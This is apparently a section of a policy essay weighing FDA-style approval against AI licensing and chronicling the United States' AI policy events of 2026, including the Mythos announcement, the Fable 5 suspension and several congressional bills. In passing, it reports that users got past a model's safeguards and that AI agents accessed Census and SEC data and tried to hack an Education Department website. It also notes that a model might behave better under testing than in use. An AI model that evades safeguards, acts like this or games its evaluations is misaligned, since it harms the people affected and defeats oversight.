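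The 1978 date is also wrong for angina, because an *Inderal advertisement* (1976) already lists it as an indication for propranolol. Patients also didn't have to wait for the label to change, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses not on its label. *Current Medical Practice and the Food and Drug Administration* (1974) found that 64.7 percent of propranolol prescriptions in hospital were for such uses.

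The underlying complaint is still reasonable. In a later American trial, heart attack patients who took propranolol had a death rate 26 percent lower than the control group's. Companies could not advertise unapproved uses, so some patients probably died because their doctors learned of the benefits late. Safer beta blockers might even have saved as many people as Wardell expected practolol to save, but that claim needs separate evidence.

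### What patients gain from review

Besides citing the thalidomide births, supporters of drug approval argue that it builds trust. Javorsky argues that before the FDA reviewed drugs, a company that paid for careful trials was at a disadvantage against rivals that skipped them. Once every company had to test, they competed on safety and efficacy, and patients and investors gained confidence. She credits this system with American dominance in biotechnology, a sector in which the United States accounted for nearly 59 percent of global value in 2021. High drug prices and generous public research funding could also explain that share.

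Carpenter and Ezell offer better evidence. European regulators long accepted weaker experiments and less complete data than the FDA did, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. Free-market theory might lead one to expect the United States to loosen its rules instead. The shift is hard to reconcile with the view that the American rules obviously cause more deaths than they prevent, although European officials may simply fear the same kind of blame as American ones.

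### How a rare catastrophe changes the answer

In a hypothetical case, a product would save 1,000 lives a year, but review delays it by two years, so 2,000 people die whom it would have saved. Without review, there is a 10 percent chance that the product kills 5,000 people. Review removes that risk, which saves 500 lives on average, but the net result is still 1,500 more deaths.

If the danger is instead a 0.1 percent chance of 10 million deaths, review saves 10,000 lives on average for the same two-year delay, which makes the delay worthwhile. The break-even probability is 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000.

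Drug regulators can measure most of the dangers they deal with. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is very probably below one in 1,000. No trial can measure a one-in-5,000 chance that a product kills 10 million people, because a developer would have to release thousands of equally dangerous products and count the catastrophes. The dispute over AI depends on a probability of this kind. People who put it at one in 100 and people who put it at one in a million can agree about the FDA's record and still disagree about whether to regulate AI the same way. Thierer's exception for catastrophic harm does not resolve this disagreement, because it also depends on how probable the harm is.

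### The case against an "FDA for algorithms"

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he favoured licensing powerful AI, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus proposed a regulator like the FDA. Thierer and Chilson replied in an essay for the Federalist Society. They argued that AI is a general-purpose form of computing, so a regulator for all of it would need expertise in everything from transport to music and would become a "shadow legislator". They said existing agencies know those fields and can recall unsafe products. They also argued that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before they were finished. They wanted officials to examine AI one use at a time and strengthen existing agencies where they find gaps.

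Their 2026 article, a response to White House adviser Kevin Hassett's proposal that year, repeats the points about breadth and speed. But it exaggerates the problem when it contrasts short-lived AI models with slow drug development, because its figure of 10 to 15 years for drugs covers everything from discovery to registration. The FDA's review of a finished application took 1.4 years on average in 1996–98, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the required experiments cost companies more than the agency's decision does. The delay for an AI model would therefore depend mainly on the tests that officials required. Still, many models don't last even 1.4 years, so an approval process as slow as the FDA's review would be unworkable.

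Chilson and Thierer also argue that approval favours large firms, which can pay for lawyers and survive delays that would ruin a start-up or an open-source project. Javorsky concedes that this happened in medicine, where small companies often depend on large ones to bring their discoveries to market. However, the cost of training already excludes most firms from the frontier of AI. According to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Altman told the senators that the small number of capable companies might make a regulator's job easier.

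Critics of AI licensing argue on constitutional grounds that AI tools produce speech, so requiring a licence could be a prior restraint, a government ban on expression before publication that American courts rarely allow. The argument is strong for a model's essays and opinions but weaker for its ability to break into a hospital's computers.

### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell examine what approval requires, without taking a position on whether it works well for medicines. They define it as a regime in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. This works for drugs partly because a molecule stays the same after approval. But other people can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when such changes make it a new product that needs a new licence. A model can also do harm before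 release if someone steals it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused and harms no one.

The tests are a bigger problem. Toxicologists know that drugs often damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage. AI researchers have no established indicators of catastrophic risk, and a model might behave better during a test than in use. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful about detecting who is building frontier models, because training them takes large data centres and a lot of money, though developers could move to countries with looser rules.

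Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that this uncertainty is a reason not to license AI. If developers cannot predict what their own models will do, he says, a government certificate would give the public a false sense of security. He would rely instead on companies' own testing and on lawsuits.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, draws the opposite conclusion. When probabilities are unknown and a catastrophe is possible, he recommends a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented example, a government following maximin would accept the 2,000 deaths from delay to rule out 10 million, without calculating the odds. If it followed the rule strictly, it would do the same even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. But delay could also have a catastrophic worst case,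 such as a pandemic that a withheld model would have helped to stop.

Tokson avoids the first problem by applying maximin only to risks that are more than trivial, but this requires estimating the risks. He suggests multiplying the chances that developers build AI more capable than people, that it acts against human interests, and that humanity dies out as a result. Each estimate can draw on precedents, such as the species that humans have driven extinct. But if each of the three estimates is ten times too high, their product is a thousand times too high. A calculated risk of 10 percent would then really be 0.01 percent, which is below the example's break-even point.

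Carpenter and Ezell suggest regulating AI more gradually, as happened with drug approval, which took most of a century to develop and began with the power to remove products already on sale. Requiring AI developers only to register models and report test results and accidents could help officials learn which measurements predict harm. Drug regulators learned in this way to approve some cancer treatments on evidence that tumours had shrunk, without waiting years for survival data. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a gradual approach is risky because the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from, and officials might then have no chance to use what they had learned.

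## How Washington responded to the AI scares of 2026

The events of 2026 only partly test the prediction that an AI incident will lead to overreaction, because nothing that alarmed Washington that spring was a disaster with victims. In April Anthropic announced that its newest model could break into widely used software, and in June the government learned that someone had got around the safeguards on a related model. In both cases people showed what a system could do, but the system had not done harm. An overreaction to events this mild would strongly support the warning, while a restrained response would prove less because officials might behave differently after a catastrophe.

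### From Mythos to a voluntary order

Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own software. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives. Pethokoukis, citing press reports, writes that Vice President Vance summoned the heads of the AI companies to discuss how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves.

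The fear had a real basis, though the announcement may have exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order to vet new models. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies would release them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The administration had promised to deregulate AI, but about a month after a demonstration it was discussing approval regulation, the kind of fast response that people who warn of overreaction predict.

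The White House dropped the idea within the month. Its chief of staff reportedly played down Hassett's remarks (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The draft order that leaked to the press asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch, and one clause ruled out reading it as authorising mandatory licences. The White House invited executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Between the previous evening and that morning, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and the venture capitalist David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, each spoke with President Trump. Trump called off the ceremony and said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China.

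Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that it was nearly identical to the leaked draft, except that it cut the period of early government access from 90 days to 30. The order also asked the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because most major developers had already agreed to let a testing centre in the Commerce Department examine their models before release.

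CSIS concluded, correctly on the evidence available on 2 June, that accelerationists still had the upper hand in the White House. A scare had led to a licensing proposal, and opponents in the industry and the administration had defeated it within four weeks. Events also counted against the warning's second premise, that officials fear blame for visible harm more than blame for delay, since the worry Trump voiced in public was about delay.

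### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration changed course ten days later. On 9 June, Anthropic had announced *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse so that Anthropic could offer it to the general public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific reason and barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it took both models offline for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

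*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how the government could act so quickly. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public comment period that a new regulation needs. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access. Officials in a hurry used a power that Congress had granted for another purpose, as Roosevelt did when he closed the banks under a wartime trading law.

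The two sides disagree about how serious the safeguard failure was. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official made the same complaint to Fox Business. Anthropic replied that the failure was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find. It added that no company could release a new model if the government held everyone to this standard.

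Whether the directive was an overreaction depends on which account is right. If rival models offered the same help, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduced the chance of an attack and disrupted a product with hundreds of millions of users for almost no benefit. If the failure unlocked what Sacks called the "operability of a cyber weapon", a short interruption may have been worthwhile. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little to judge by.

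The restriction was brief. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the directive. Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day, though the Cato Institute notes that it had tighter safeguards, which route more requests to weaker models.

### Reactions to the directive

In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer object that the directive was unexplained and set a precedent. They compare it to the FDA telling everyone, without warning, to stop drinking milk. A drug company at least knows what it must prove and roughly how long the review will take, whereas an AI company that fears a sudden letter will hold back new models. Their concern about precedent proved justified within two weeks, when OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly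 at the government's request.

Other free-market writers advise legislators to wait until a panic has passed. Chilson and Thierer instead asked Congress to act while the alarm was fresh, which is harder to reconcile with their warning about overreaction. The Cato Institute made a similar request. It called the voluntary reviews "a licensing system in disguise" and argued that even the FDA, which it dislikes as a model, must decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. Both now saw an executive acting without rules as the immediate danger and a hasty statute as the lesser risk.

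Some conservatives blamed Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026) argues that the company had begged for intervention by advertising its products as dangerous, then complained when the government believed it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who said much the same. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, Anthropic would be an availability entrepreneur whose campaign went further than it intended. Its warnings probably did prepare officials to expect the worst. But the government responded to its loudest warning, in April, with a voluntary order, and it was a report from another company that prompted the directive. Anthropic had also asked for a different kind of intervention, a power to block models on the basis of outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary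 decisions.

The directive may also have had little to do with fear. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and the defence secretary celebrated the directive as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he could not tell whether the directive was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security.

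The more the directive was meant to punish Anthropic for its feud with the Pentagon, the weaker it is as evidence that Washington panicked. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that punishment was not the only motive, since OpenAI had no such feud. But OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, and the feud is a plausible reason for the difference.

The directive's speed fits the prediction well, and so does its effect on users, all of whom lost access because of a concern about some of them. But it covered only two models from one company, whereas the warning is about rules that hold back a whole technology.

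### What remained after the government backed down

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the reversal had largely restored the situation of early June. The quick retreat counts against the premise that restrictions last. The government never withdrew a major restriction on reactor operators or drug companies in under three weeks. The interruption did harm that everyone could see. Customers lost a product they were using, investors had reason to wonder whether American AI companies were a safe investment, and critics warned that China would benefit.

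Some restraints on AI companies remained, though less visibly. Anthropic promised to give federal officials its future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating safeguard failures. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI, 2026) had argued on 26 June that the voluntary order was turning into compulsory preapproval. In July, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report, cited two people who said the White House had started choosing which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied the claim and said that release decisions rested with the companies.

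The arrangement became more formal but no more public. The administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that would require approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

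This informal system is the best evidence from 2026 that restrictions can outlive the event that prompted them. It had lasted about five months by December, and companies that depend on federal contracts and goodwill have little reason to challenge it. But no statute requires it, so a president could drop it as easily as this one adopted it. Its costs are hard to estimate while its terms are secret. The fourth premise also requires the system to outlast the fear, which can't be tested yet because people were more afraid by the autumn than they had been in June.

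### Alarm in September

Incidents over the summer came closer to actual harm. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) refers to a string of cyberattacks that used AI. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

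People inside the companies added to the alarm. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. Digital Market Reports noted that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. A resignation can make people judge a danger more likely, much as an AI incident can.

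On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. They cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and asked for binding standards set by the government and checked by independent auditors. Unlike Thierer, who warned of overreaction, they feared that Washington would respond to real warnings with voluntary agreements, and that companies would disclose only what suited them.

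On 29 September, the White House announced a new executive order and an accord with six AI companies, and the vice president praised the choice to work with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies set no deadlines until early December, when they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

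### The bills of autumn 2026

Congress produced stricter proposals than the White House did, but it passed no law. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The most drastic proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September and introduced later that month. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause in the most advanced work.

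In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call the bill's measures some of the most radical in the history of American legislation. They also find the bill inconsistent with Sanders's earlier plan to fund public programmes from AI companies' profits, because a paused industry would earn less. They argue against dismissing the bill as too extreme to matter, because politicians and journalists now discuss such ideas openly.

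Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a more specific objection, that by its sponsors' own account the bill would ban products already in use. The bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and its sponsors have said that existing models can automate such research. Some people who want strong regulation also oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) repeats the call for an AI agency that he made to the Senate in 2023 and says a temporary pause may be necessary, but he rejects a permanent ban by one country acting alone.

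If Congress passed this bill because of the summer's cyberattacks, it would be close to what free-market and accelerationist writers predict. Both sponsors resemble Kefauver in 1962 because they had campaigned against large AI companies on economic grounds before the attacks gave them a new argument. But thalidomide got Kefauver's bill through Congress, and theirs has not yet passed. Casar has since proposed a shorter bill aimed only at AI that designs better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

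Hashim and colleagues describe three more serious proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
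- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

The proposals show that opinion in Congress moved towards restriction during the year. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte wrote a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. But the proposals don't obviously result from panic. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow, and its main rules would probably first apply to models that do not yet exist.

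Companies have also tried to shape the legislation. Chilson and Thierer predicted in June that Anthropic would offer FDA-style licensing as a replacement for the export controls. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, proposed lighter regulation instead. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. The draft and the telephone calls in May suggest that large AI companies have more power to soften a reaction than the utilities had after Three Mile Island.

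### The votes on data centres

Part of the techlash of 2026 was a reaction to data centres rather than to any AI incident. On 3 November residents of 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the industry on nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B reported that opponents complained of higher utility bills, heavy water use and air pollution. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

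These complaints would exist even if Mythos had never found a flaw in any software. The ballot results are therefore not evidence that a frightening event leads to overreaction, though they may slow AI development by making it harder to build computing capacity. The results show that many voters had their own reasons to want limits on the industry. Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a halt to data centre construction, well before he proposed to ban superintelligence. A politician who wanted to restrict AI after a disaster could appeal to the same voters.
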